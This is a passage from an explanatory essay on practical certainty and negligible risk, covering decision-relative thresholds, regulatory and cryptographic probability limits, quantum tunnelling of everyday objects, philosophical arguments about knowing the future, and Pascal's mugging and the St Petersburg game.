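Buffon and Borel defined a claim as practically certain if the probability that it is false is below a fixed threshold t. The alternative is to define practical certainty relative to a decision, so that a risk is negligible if ignoring it does not change the choice.

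The limit for a given choice takes one line of algebra. Suppose that an act is better than the alternative by an amount g if a claim is true, and worse by an amount L if it is false. If q is the probability that the claim is false, the expected advantage of the act is:

(1 − q) × g − q × L

This is positive exactly when q × (g + L) is less than g, which means:

q < g / (g + L)

Someone who ignored the risk would choose the act, since g is positive. Someone who took the risk into account would also choose it if the probability of the loss were below this limit. Above the limit, ignoring the risk leads to the wrong choice. For a gain of 1 against a loss of ten million, the limit is 1/10,000,001, or about one in ten million.

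| Choice that relies on the claim | Gain if true | Loss if false | Largest negligible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an umbrella at home | £1 | £10 | 0.09 |
| Sitting on a chair without checking its joints | £1 | £1,000 | 0.001 |
| Staking £10 million to gain £1 | £1 | £10 million | 1 × 10^−7 |
| Staking £10 million to gain a penny | £0.01 | £10 million | 1 × 10^−9 |

With more than two options, the risk has to be below the limit in every comparison between the act and another option. If g is zero, as in a bet that can lose but can't win, the limit is zero and no positive risk is negligible.

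This definition accounts for an objection that Buffon struggled with. Someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend will write a note about it the same day, in case they die. Buffon answered that people do this out of honesty and for the friend's peace of mind, not out of fear. But if the effort of writing the note is worth a penny and the deposit is £1,000, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. Buffon's figure for the risk of dying that day was about ten times as high, so the note is worth writing even if the writer feels no fear.

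Buffon and Gibbon can then both be right. On an ordinary day, a man of 56 has no easy way to avoid a 1 in 10,190 risk of dying, so thinking about it would change nothing he does. The probability is almost the same in Gibbon's lottery, but there it could affect what he does, because he might be able to pay someone to take his name off the list, and he would probably pay a good deal.

The limit also doesn't depend on the unit of time. If someone faces the same choice every day for a year and the gains and losses add up, both sides of the comparison are 365 times as large, so the largest negligible daily risk stays the same. With Buffon's threshold, by contrast, a risk can be negligible each day but far from negligible over the year.

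A fixed threshold saves people from weighing up every choice and, as Bernoulli pointed out, stops a judge from adjusting the standard to suit the case. The decision-relative limit takes more work. It requires an estimate of q, which may be badly wrong, and it assumes that people should maximize expected value even when probabilities are tiny, which some philosophers deny. People can combine the two by choosing a fixed threshold for a class of decisions with similar stakes, but that threshold will fail for any decision in which the possible loss is much larger than usual.

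### What rounding up to one does to other probabilities

Once someone treats a claim as certain, they reason as if it were true, and this affects their other probabilities. Lindley's proof that the effect is small takes only a few steps. Let M be the claim, with P(M) = 1 − e, and let A be any other claim. By the rules of probability:

P(A) = P(A|M) × (1 − e) + P(A|not-M) × e

Subtracting P(A|M) from both sides gives:

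P(A) − P(A|M) = e × (P(A|not-M) − P(A|M))

Both conditional probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. Treating M as certain therefore shifts the probability of A by at most e. Lindley gave the bound as 2e, which is looser than necessary for a single claim. The bound of e can't be tighter, because if A is M itself, its probability shifts from 1 − e to 1, a change of exactly e.

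If the sitter's credence that the chair will hold is 0.999999, treating it as one changes no other credence by more than one in a million. This bound applies only to the absolute size of the change. The probability that the chair will collapse falls from one in a million to zero, which is an infinite change in log odds.

The bound also doesn't limit the error in an expected value, because an expected value multiplies each probability by what is at stake. If an act is worth V₁ when M is true and V₀ when M is false, ignoring e changes its expected value by e × (V₁ − V₀), and the proof doesn't limit the gap between V₁ and V₀. Someone who rounds a one-in-a-million risk down to zero will therefore wrongly turn down a £1 precaution against a loss of £10 million, even though the expected loss is £10.

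New evidence can also make e much larger, which is why Lindley advised people to be ready to abandon a simplified model. The rules of probability show what kind of evidence could do this. The probability that M is false and E happens is at most e, so dividing by P(E) gives:

P(not-M|E) ≤ e / P(E)

Evidence that had a 1% probability can therefore multiply e by at most 100. For the probability of M to fall to 50% or lower, the evidence must have had a probability of at most 2e. If e is one in a million, a person can keep treating M as certain until they observe something they would have given a probability of about one in 500,000 or less. Even such an observation may not make M less probable, since any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses is that improbable.

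### Thresholds in use

Aviation has one of the best-known fixed thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires any system failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to be "extremely improbable". A 2024 rule defines this as a failure not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of one type. Official guidance gives the threshold as an average probability of about 10^−9 or less per flight hour.

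The number in the guidance comes from historical accident rates. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the rate for all system failures was about 10^−7 per hour. The regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the 10^−7 equally among them, which gives 10^−9 per hour for each.

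Kolmogorov's remark about large numbers of claims applies here. Suppose an airliner type has 5,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, or 3 × 10^8 hours in all. A failure exactly at the limit then has a 26% probability of happening at least once, so "not expected" is a fair description. But if all 100 possible failures were at the limit, about 30 failures would happen. The standard is reasonable only because most possible failures are much less likely than the limit allows. In addition to the numerical limit, the 2024 rule bans any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure seems.

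For cancer, US regulators often start from an added lifetime risk of one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration uses this level for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in food, and treats it as no significant increase in risk. It proposed one in 100 million in 1973 but settled on one in a million in 1977. If all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States ran the full extra risk, about 340 more would get cancer in their lifetimes, compared with roughly 136 million who would get it anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency also starts from one in a million when it sets goals for cleaning up contaminated sites, but generally accepts risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Within that range it can weigh the cost and difficulty of a cleanup, so its practice is closer to the decision-relative definition than a fixed threshold of one in a million would be.

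Cryptographers use much smaller thresholds where doing so takes little computation. The digital signature standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based the number of rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test on error probabilities such as 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A few more rounds take a computer almost no time, so there is little reason to accept a larger error probability, although a hardware fault is far more likely than an error at this level.

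NIST's 2007 standard for GCM, a widely used encryption method, sets a much looser limit. Each message needs a number that the same key has never used before, and a repeat can expose the messages. The standard allows a probability of a repeat of at most 2^−32, or about 2 × 10^−10. If a computer picks the numbers at random from 2^96 possibilities, a key can encrypt 2^32 messages (about four billion) with a probability of a repeat of about 2^−33. Under a limit of 2^−100, each key could encrypt only one message, because even two random numbers have a probability of 2^−96 of being the same.

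## Quantum tunnelling of everyday objects

Quantum mechanics gives a marble some chance of passing through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The chance is far below Borel's cutoff of 10^−1000 but above zero. Some philosophers have argued from chances like this that people know very little about the future. The strength of the argument depends partly on the size of the chances, which physicists can estimate.

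### How tunnelling works

In classical physics, a ball that lacks the energy to reach the top of a hill always rolls back. In quantum mechanics, a particle has a wave function, and the square of its size at each place gives the probability of finding the particle there. The wave function extends into a barrier that the particle lacks the energy to cross classically, and shrinks with distance inside it. If the barrier is thin, some of the wave function remains on the far side, so the particle has a chance of turning up there. Physicists call this tunnelling.

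George Gamow proposed quantum tunnelling in 1928 to explain why some atomic nuclei emit particles that seem to lack the energy to escape. *myPhysmatics* (2025) describes it as a natural result of the wavelike motion of particles, and not weird. The University of Zurich's *Tunneling* says the Sun would not shine without it, because nuclei there have to tunnel to get close enough to fuse. Scanning tunnelling microscopes also rely on electrons tunnelling between a very fine tip and the surface under study. The current changes so sharply with the width of the gap that the microscope can map individual atoms.

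Suppose a particle of mass m and energy E meets a barrier of height V (also an energy) and thickness L. Inside the barrier, Schrödinger's equation makes the wave function shrink with depth x as exp(−κx), where

κ = sqrt(2m(V − E)) / ħ

and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. On the far side, the wave function is smaller by a factor of exp(−κL). The probability depends on its square, so the chance of tunnelling is roughly:

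P ≈ exp(−2κL)

The exact formula also has a factor that depends on the ratio of E to V, which matters for electrons. In the University of Zurich's example, an electron with an energy of 0.01 electronvolts meets a barrier ten times as high and half a nanometer thick. The exact formula gives it a 34% chance of getting through, while the rough formula gives 21%. The exact chance falls to about 7% if the barrier is one nanometer thick, and to about three in ten million if it is five nanometers thick.

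### The calculation for a marble

Now suppose a 5 g marble rolls toward a ridge 10 cm thick, and has 0.05 joules too little energy to get over it. This is about the energy needed to lift the marble one meter. The formula gives:

κ = sqrt(2 × 0.005 × 0.05) / (1.05 × 10^−34) ≈ 2.1 × 10^32 per meter

2κL ≈ 2 × (2.1 × 10^32) × 0.1 ≈ 4 × 10^31

Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, turns this into a power of ten. The chance that the marble tunnels through the ridge is about 10^(−1.8 × 10^31). If someone wrote this out as a decimal with digits 2 mm wide, the row of zeros would be about 40 times the width of the observable universe.

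Repeated attempts would not make tunnelling likely. Suppose each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a marble that had hit such a ridge 10^43 times a second since the Big Bang. That would be about 4 × 10^140 attempts. Multiplying the probability of tunnelling by this number gives the expected number of successes. This adds about 141 to the exponent of −1.8 × 10^31, which changes only about the last three of its 32 digits.

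By the decision-relative standard of practical certainty, someone who gains a penny by ignoring the risk of quantum tunnelling would be wrong to do so only if they could lose more than about 10^(1.8 × 10^31) pounds.

The marble is much less likely to tunnel than all the molecules in a mole of gas are to gather in the left half of their box. Each of the 6.02 × 10^23 molecules has a probability of one half of being there, so the chance that all of them are is (1/2)^(6.02 × 10^23), or about 10^(−1.8 × 10^23). The exponent for the marble is 100 million times as large, so its chance of tunnelling is about the same as the chance of finding all the gas in the left half on 100 million independent checks in a row.

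The marble is also much more likely to go over the ridge than through it. Air molecules and the ground constantly jostle it, and the chance that they give it an extra energy D at a given moment is roughly exp(−D/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 27°C, kT is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules, so the chance of gaining 0.05 joules is about 10^(−5 × 10^18). The University of Zurich compares the two routes for a ping-pong ball and a barrier 50 cm high. It gives 10^30 zeros after the decimal point for tunnelling and 10^20 for thermal fluctuation, and adds that "neither will ever happen". The formula above gives closer to 10^18 zeros for the ball's thermal route, which makes the gap even wider. If a marble did turn up on the far side of a ridge, almost certainly either someone had moved it or the observer had made a mistake.

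### Why published estimates differ

Other estimates for everyday objects differ enormously, mostly because they use different barriers. Chang's *What are the odds of me experiencing Quantum Tunneling* considers a 50 kg person running at 1 meter per second toward a 30-joule barrier 1 meter thick. The runner has 25 joules of energy, only 5 joules less than the barrier. In *Physics in the information age* (2019), a 1 g dime meets a wall 1 cm thick, and the barrier is the energy needed to break enough molecular bonds to open a hole for the dime. *Harry Potter and the Concussion at Platform Nine and Three Quarters* (Garratley, Davies and colleagues, 2016) considers a 60 kg boy running at a concrete wall 10 cm thick.

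| Object | Energy of the barrier | Chance of tunnelling |
|---|---|---|
| Dime | 1.6 × 10^−5 joules | about 10^(−4 × 10^27) |
| Marble | 0.05 joules more than the marble has | about 10^(−1.8 × 10^31) |
| Chang's runner | 30 joules | about 10^(−1.8 × 10^35) |
| Harry Potter | 1.7 × 10^20 joules | about 10^(−2 × 10^45) |

The barrier in the last row is the wall's rest energy, mc², which is the energy that would be released if the whole wall were turned into energy. This is more than the world's electricity use in a year and much more than is needed to get past a wall. Garratley and colleagues also left out the wall's thickness. Their formula, exp(−4κ), is correct for a wall 2 meters thick, so even with their barrier the exponent should be 20 times smaller.

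The exponent is proportional to the square root of the energy the marble lacks to clear the barrier, so a moderate error in that energy causes a proportionally smaller error in the exponent. If the shortfall were a hundred times larger, the exponent would be only ten times larger.

### Whether a marble counts as one particle

All of these estimates treat the object as a single particle. ZapperZ (2015), a physicist who did doctoral research on electron tunnelling, objects to this in *Why You Can't Quantum Tunnel Through a Wall*, and answers no to the popular question of whether a ball can tunnel through a wall. One reason is that the probability is so small. ZapperZ is willing to say that something doesn't happen if it has a negligible chance of happening within the age of the universe.

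Another reason is that an object tunnels only if all its parts get through together. Even a hydrogen molecule consists of two protons and two electrons, which have very different chances of getting through because whatever repels the electrons attracts the oppositely charged protons. Large objects also lose their quantum behavior unless all their parts stay in step, a condition called coherence. Experimenters had to cool and isolate buckyballs, which are molecules of 60 carbon atoms, to show quantum interference with them.

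Derek Potter, commenting on the article, correctly pointed out that none of this makes the probability exactly zero, and Cromwell's rule needs only a positive probability. ZapperZ's objection is better read as a warning that the formula for one particle may give the wrong value for this tiny probability.

The single-particle formula is fairly reasonable for the ridge, because gravity pulls on every part of the marble in proportion to its mass. Treating the atoms separately gives the same answer. *Demystifying Arrow of Time* (2024) notes that if one particle has a chance P of tunnelling through a wall, M independent particles all do so with a chance of about P^M. Suppose the marble has N equal atoms, each with 1/N of its mass and 1/N of its energy shortfall. Then κ for each atom is 1/N of κ for the marble, so each atom has a chance of exp(−2κL/N), and the chance that all N tunnel is exp(−2κL).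 The marble has about 1.5 × 10^23 atoms, so each atom's chance is about 10^(−1.2 × 10^8).

*On the quantum "self-teleportation" probability of a human body* (2017) reaches a similar result for the chance that a person turns up 50 km away after one second, with no barrier to cross. The answer has the same order of magnitude whether the calculation treats the body as separate parts or as one object. Treating it as one object would require freezing all its internal motion.

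For a solid wall, the formula is only a rough guide, because the marble's atoms would interact with the wall's atoms in complicated ways. But to give the marble even a one-in-a-billion chance, a better calculation would have to reduce the exponent 2κL from 4 × 10^31 to about 21.

### Tunnelling in an electrical circuit

The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics does not contradict this, because the prizewinning work showed a circuit changing state while the circuit itself stayed where it was. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (2025), John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won for discovering "macroscopic quantum mechanical tunnelling and energy quantisation in an electric circuit". *Nobel Prize 2025* (attoworld, 2025) describes the circuit as something a person can hold, which changes state "as if passing straight through a wall".

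The three did the experiments in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley (Skuse, 2025, *Nobel Prize in Physics 2025*). They used superconductors, which carry current without resistance. The electrons in a superconductor form Cooper pairs, which share a single wave function. If a thin insulating layer separates two superconductors, a current can still flow across it with no voltage. An energy barrier separates this zero-voltage state from one with a voltage. In classical physics, the circuit stays in the zero-voltage state unless it gains enough energy to get over the barrier.

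Electronic Design's *2025 Physics Nobel Prize Awarded for Large-Scale Electron-Tunneling Insight* explains that the researchers slowly raised the current and watched for a voltage, which showed that the circuit had escaped. Heat can also push a circuit over the barrier, so they had to distinguish thermal escapes from tunnelling. Cooling the circuit makes thermal escapes rarer but hardly affects tunnelling, so the escape rate stops falling below some temperature. Physicists look for the same levelling-off in magnets, according to *Macroscopic Quantum Tunneling of Ferromagnetic Domain Walls*.

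Only one quantity tunnelled in the circuit, the difference in phase between the wave functions on the two sides of the insulating layer. Phase is the position of a wave in its cycle. A great many Cooper pairs take part, and the Quantum Computing Report's *Clarke, Devoret and Martinis Awarded Nobel Prize in Physics* (2025) calls the circuit a large artificial atom. But the phase difference has a very small effective mass, so changing it quickly takes little energy. *Macroscopic Quantum Tunneling of Ferromagnetic Domain Walls* lists a small effective mass among the conditions for seeing such tunnelling in magnets.

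The circuit effectively makes several billion escape attempts a second, so if it usually escapes within a second, its exponent can't be much above 22. The marble's exponent is 4 × 10^31. The experiments show that a large number of particles does not by itself prevent tunnelling. But moving a marble to the other side of a ridge means moving all 5 g of it, and describing the motion with a different quantity doesn't reduce that mass.

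### An argument against knowing the future

In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider a marble that tunnels through a whole house and lands on the ground underneath. If quantum mechanics gives this a chance above zero, then "the marble will land on the floor" has a chance of being false, and so does almost every other claim about the future. They want to avoid concluding that nobody knows such claims, but they would rather not rely on the hope that the world is deterministic, because ordinary knowledge would then depend on how physics turns out.

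One version of the problem uses conjunction, which means joining claims with "and". It resembles the lottery paradox, but concerns knowledge.

1. Suzy knows many claims about the future, each of which has a high chance of being true.
2. If someone knows P and knows Q, and competently deduces "P and Q" from them without losing that knowledge, they know "P and Q".
3. Suzy deduces the conjunction of all her claims step by step, so she knows it.
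4. With enough claims, the conjunction has a low chance of being true.
5. Nobody knows something that has a low chance of being true.

These can't all be correct. Someone who keeps the fourth and fifth must either give up the second and accept that a person can know each of several things without knowing their conjunction, or give up the first and accept that people know little about the future.

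The fifth needs some care. Suppose Suzy gives the name "Lucky" to whoever will win a lottery with a million tickets. She knows that Lucky will win, although that person has only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore apply the principle to the chance that Suzy's belief turns out true. That chance is one, since the name would have referred to whoever won. They add that the case causes trouble for the Principal Principle, because Suzy is certain that Lucky's chance is one in a million, but her credence that Lucky will win should be one.

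Many philosophers would give up the second step. Rothschild and Spectre discuss views on which we can know a claim only if its probability exceeds some threshold less than one. As with the threshold view of belief, two claims can each exceed the threshold when their conjunction doesn't.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument doesn't use conjunction in this way. It starts from the idea that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that a person who knows something could not easily have believed it falsely. Philosophers usually express this with possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. A belief is safe if it isn't false in any world close to the actual one. If every world with a chance above zero counted as close, almost no belief about the future would be safe, so a defender of safety has to deny that all such worlds are close. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio use a weaker principle,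 that anything with a high chance of happening does happen in some close world. For example, a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down.

1. A huge number of people each drop a marble, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor.
2. With enough people, the chance that at least one marble tunnels is high.
3. So in some close world, at least one marble tunnels and its owner has a false belief.
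4. So at least one of the people does not know that their marble will land on the floor.
5. They all have the same evidence and face the same risk, so if one of them doesn't know, none of them does.
6. Whether someone knows where their marble will land shouldn't depend on how many other people are dropping marbles.
7. So a person who drops a marble alone doesn't know either.

Requiring a true belief in only most close worlds would avoid this, but someone could then know that P, know that if P they should do something, and correctly deduce that they should do it without knowing that they should. Another option is to judge closeness separately for each person, giving extra weight to what matters to them. That leads to odd results, such as knowing that a friend will live through the night but not knowing it of a stranger on the same evidence. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio take seriously the option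 of judging closeness separately for each belief, although someone could then probably know each of two claims and correctly deduce their conjunction without knowing it.

### Williamson's reply

In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson accepts that people know things about the future that have a small chance of being false, and that the problem arises for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. But in *Probability and Danger* (2009), he rejects the choice between skepticism and giving up the principle that someone who knows each of several claims can know their conjunction. In his view, safety is not the same as low risk.

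The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out his argument. If someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anybody else, then they are safe from being shot. This wouldn't follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks can add up to a large one. Similarly, if someone was shot, they weren't safe from being shot, although their risk may have been small. Both inferences are valid if "safe" means that the event doesn't happen in any close world.

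On this account, each belief about the marbles is safe if no marble tunnels in any close world. The conjunction is then safe too, and someone who competently deduces it can know it, even if the conjunction's chance is close to zero. Williamson has to reject the principle that events with a high chance happen in some close world. He suggests that a world may fail to be close because something in it "bucks a relevant trend", and a tunnelling marble would do so.

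Some judgments about ordinary cases support separating knowledge from chance. Most people say that a lottery ticket holder can't know from the odds alone that their ticket will lose, but can know that it lost by reading the result in a newspaper. Yet the risk of a misprint may be larger than the chance of winning. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, explains this by how much would have to change for each belief to be false. For the ticket to win, only a few balls would have to fall differently, while a misprint would have to get past several editors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a printing glitch could be a smaller change than seven balls landing in the right places.

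A drawback of Williamson's position is that it breaks the connection between danger and chance that made safety attractive. If at least one marble is almost sure to tunnel, it is odd to say that nobody is in danger of being wrong. The oddness is limited, however, because knowledge requires truth, so the chance that anyone knows the conjunction can't be higher than the chance that it is true. Somebody would know it only in the extraordinary case where no marble tunnelled. If a person's evidence is what they know, the conjunction would then have an evidential probability of one and a chance close to zero, and it would have been foolish to bet on it beforehand.

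By contrast, Goodman and Salow's *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) defines knowledge and belief in terms of how normal different possibilities are, and normality in terms of probability. On their account, people believe only highly probable claims, so nobody could know the improbable conjunction.

Long chains of reasoning cause a similar problem. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy makes a million deductions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong without her noticing. Her chance of making no mistakes is about 37%. If she makes none, and knowledge survives each competent step, she knows the conclusion. But John, who can't follow the reasoning and believes whatever Suzy believes, doesn't seem to know it. His belief is true in exactly the same close worlds as hers, so safety alone can't explain the difference.

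### Whether the quantum chances are large enough to matter

The philosophers Igor Douven and Jos Uffink replied that the quantum probabilities are too small to pose a real threat. They thought people could go on conjoining claims without the risks adding up to anything that matters.

The figure for the marble supports them. As with the practically certain claims that Kolmogorov discussed, the chance that at least one claim is false is no more than the sum of the chances that each is false. A person who added one claim about a marble every second for 100 years would have about 3 × 10^9 claims. Even with 10^100 claims, the chance that any of them was false would still be about 10^(−1.8 × 10^31). It would take roughly 10^(1.8 × 10^31) marbles for the chance to reach one half. No conjunction of such claims that Suzy or anybody else could form has a low chance of being true, so she can keep the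 second step of the argument from conjunction for them.

This reply is less effective against the argument from safety, which doesn't depend on a realistic number of marbles. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio need only the possibility of a world with enough marbles, and the sixth step then extends the conclusion to a single marble. An infinite universe might actually contain enough, although far beyond anything we could observe. Someone who relies on the size of the chances would have to reject the sixth step or the principle about high chances, as Williamson does.

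The reply also works only for quantum events as improbable as a marble tunnelling. A given radium atom has a chance of about 1.2 in a million of decaying on a given day. The chance that none decays that day is about 31% for a million such atoms and about 0.0007% for ten million, so conjoining claims that are each very likely quickly produces an unlikely one. But people may hesitate to say they know that a particular atom won't decay today, for the same reason that they hesitate to say they know a lottery ticket will lose.

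Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, discusses two of Hájek's examples that fall on either side of this line. In the first, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of tunnelling through the floor, so Hájek concludes that "if I were to drop this plate, it would break" is false. Boylan argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that people know very little about the future. The second is a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.9999. The chance that 100 million tosses would all land heads is about 10^−4343, though it is tempting to say of each toss that it would.

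Most ordinary claims about the future are more like the coin than the plate. A falling marble might roll into a heating vent, or a dog might catch it. If Suzy has 5,000 independent beliefs about next year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is less than 1%. Douven and Uffink's reply doesn't help with these beliefs if the risks are objective chances.

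The chances of everyday events depend on how much quantum randomness affects them. In a deterministic world, the one in 1,000 would only measure Suzy's ignorance, and each of her beliefs would already have a chance of zero or one. Our world is probably not deterministic, but a dog's next move could still have a chance as small as the marble's rather than one in 1,000. Where quantum events do have large effects, as when a Geiger counter sets off an alarm, the chances can be as large as those of any lottery. For claims that depend on such events, the choice remains between giving up conjunction, accepting Williamson's view and admitting ignorance.

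## Ignoring tiny probabilities in decisions

The chance that a marble tunnels through a ridge is too small to affect any real choice, because nobody has enough to lose. But anyone can promise or threaten any amount, and under Cromwell's rule the listener can't give the promise or threat probability zero. However small the probability, a large enough reward gives a large expected value. So a person who obeys the rule and maximizes expected value seems forced to do what whoever makes the largest promise or threat demands.

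### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 essay, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*.

An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of this and refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount, Pascal replies that he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The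 money is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18, or 100 days, minus the one day the money is worth. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal assumes that his credence in the promise stays the same however large the promise gets, that the value of happy days grows in exact proportion to their number, without limit, and that every outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Most proposed solutions reject one of these assumptions, but some philosophers think that Pascal did the right thing.

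### Probabilities that shrink as the promise grows

Pascal had a point when he said that the larger promise was less credible. A liar can easily promise any amount, so a huge promise is better evidence of lying than of magic. If Pascal's credence fell in proportion to the promise, from 1 in 1,000 for 100 livres to 1 in 200,000 for 20,000 livres, every promise would have an expected value of 0.1 livres, and none would be worth giving up 10 livres for.

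Yudkowsky explained why a standard way of setting priors doesn't give this result. In his version, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple hypotheses, halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for roughly every extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it.

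But a short program can describe an enormous number. Writing 10^(10^10) instead of 10^10 takes only a few more characters. If they add 24 binary digits to the program, the prior falls by a factor of about 17 million, while the number of people at stake rises by a factor that has almost 10 billion digits. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would calculate such probabilities instead of dismissing the threat, and he admitted he had no satisfactory answer.

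A common reply is that the mugger might be just as likely to kill the people only if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel. This works only if the probabilities are exactly equal. If the mugger is even slightly more likely to do what he says than the opposite, that small difference times 3^^^^3 is an astronomical number of expected deaths. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes a similar point about infinite rewards, saying it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities matched in every case.

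The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why credence in a promise should fall as fast as the promise grows, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls the leverage penalty. If one person controls the fate of N others, then at most about one person in N can be in that position, so anybody who seems to be in it should start with a prior of about 1/N that they are.

Under this penalty, no evidence an onlooker could get would be enough to make the mugger's claim believable. Suppose he claims power over 10^100 people and then proves it by rearranging the stars. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the onlooker is hallucinating, the sight can multiply the odds of the claim by at most a trillion, which raises its probability from about 10^−100 to about 10^−88. The penalty satisfies Cromwell's rule, since the prior is above zero, but it still produces the closed mind that the rule was supposed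 to prevent.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will change it, rather than on magic. Doubting outlandish claims is therefore less help against his argument.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin fixes the probabilities, so nobody can escape by adjusting their priors. Someone tosses the coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, which has a probability of 1/2^k, the player wins £2^k. Each possible prize adds £1 to the expected value:

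(1/2 × £2) + (1/4 × £4) + (1/8 × £8) + … = £1 + £1 + £1 + …

The game's expected payout is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play, although there is a 7 in 8 chance of winning £8 or less.

According to the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 and his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738. Daniel argued that an extra pound is worth less to people the more they have. If a prize's value is the logarithm of its amount, the game's expected value is the logarithm of 4, the same as £4 for certain. This solution doesn't work if the prizes grow faster. With a prize of e^(2^k) pounds for a first head on toss k, the logarithm is 2^k and the expected value is infinite again.

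Real banks also have limited money. If the bank has only £1 billion and pays that in place of any larger prize, the game's expected payout is about £31. That explains why nobody should pay much for a real game, but it doesn't explain what to do if the prizes are happy days in unlimited supply.

### The case for a cutoff

Nicolaus preferred another solution, writing in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (quoted in Beckstead and Thomas 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*). Philosophers call this small-probability discounting or Nicolausian discounting. In its simplest form, a person chooses a cutoff, treats every outcome less probable than that as having zero probability, and maximizes expected value over the rest. This doesn't break Cromwell's rule if the person ignores the outcome only when choosing and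 keeps a positive credence in it, which evidence can still raise.

Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. In the St Petersburg game, the probability of a first head is 1 in 8,192 on toss 13 and 1 in 16,384 on toss 14, so only the first 13 outcomes count. Each adds £1 to the expected value, so the game is worth £13. That price is no longer absurd, although a player who pays it still loses money seven times out of eight.

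| Cutoff | Largest prize that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £512 | £9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £8,192 | £13 |
| 1 in a million | £524,288 | £19 |
| 1 in a billion | £536,870,912 | £29 |
| 10^−50 (Borel's cosmic limit) | about £9 × 10^49 | £166 |

The cutoff makes little difference to the price here, because multiplying the odds against a prize by a thousand adds only about £10.

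Buffon defended his cutoff of 1 in 10,000 by pointing to the risks that people ignore every day. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, opposes ignoring tiny probabilities but describes two more recent arguments for it. One is from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who noted in 2014 that every sensible decision rule lets people ignore outcomes of probability zero. He argued that because people have limited time and can't measure probabilities with unlimited precision, the rule must allow some margin of error, so people may also ignore probabilities that are close enough to zero.

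Wilkinson replies that the new rule, "ignore probabilities below e", would need its own margin of error, which would allow people to ignore probabilities below 2e, then 3e, and so on up to 1. Smith could answer that the margin only covers errors in measurement and doesn't grow each time somebody restates the rule. But a player who knows from the coin that a prize has a probability of exactly 1 in 16,384 has made no measurement error, so the margin wouldn't justify ignoring that prize.

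Smith also seems to prefer a cutoff that varies with the gamble. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, he would set the cutoff below the probability of the least likely one, so that the person ignores nothing. Such a cutoff limits the value of the St Petersburg game, which has no least likely prize, but it doesn't give Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger.

Bradley Monton's 2019 argument does allow Pascal to refuse the mugger. A standard reason for maximizing expected value is that, over enough independent gambles, the average result almost certainly ends up close to the expected value. Monton objects that each person has only one short life. If Pascal accepted the mugger's offer every day for 80 years, the probability that the mugger would ever keep his promise would be about 3 × 10^−12, so Pascal would almost certainly pay about 29,000 times and get nothing.

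Wilkinson accepts that this is a good reason for caution when people choose for themselves, but thinks it is weaker when they choose for the good of the world, which depends on countless decisions by different people. Even if 8 billion people each took Pascal's gamble every day for 80 years, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of them would win. But counting everyone's decisions makes Monton's objection much weaker for a 1 in a million chance of saving many lives, because a few thousand people with several thousand such chances each would probably succeed several times. Wilkinson also thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, in which case somebody would eventually win even at the mugger's odds.

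### Splitting a risk until it disappears

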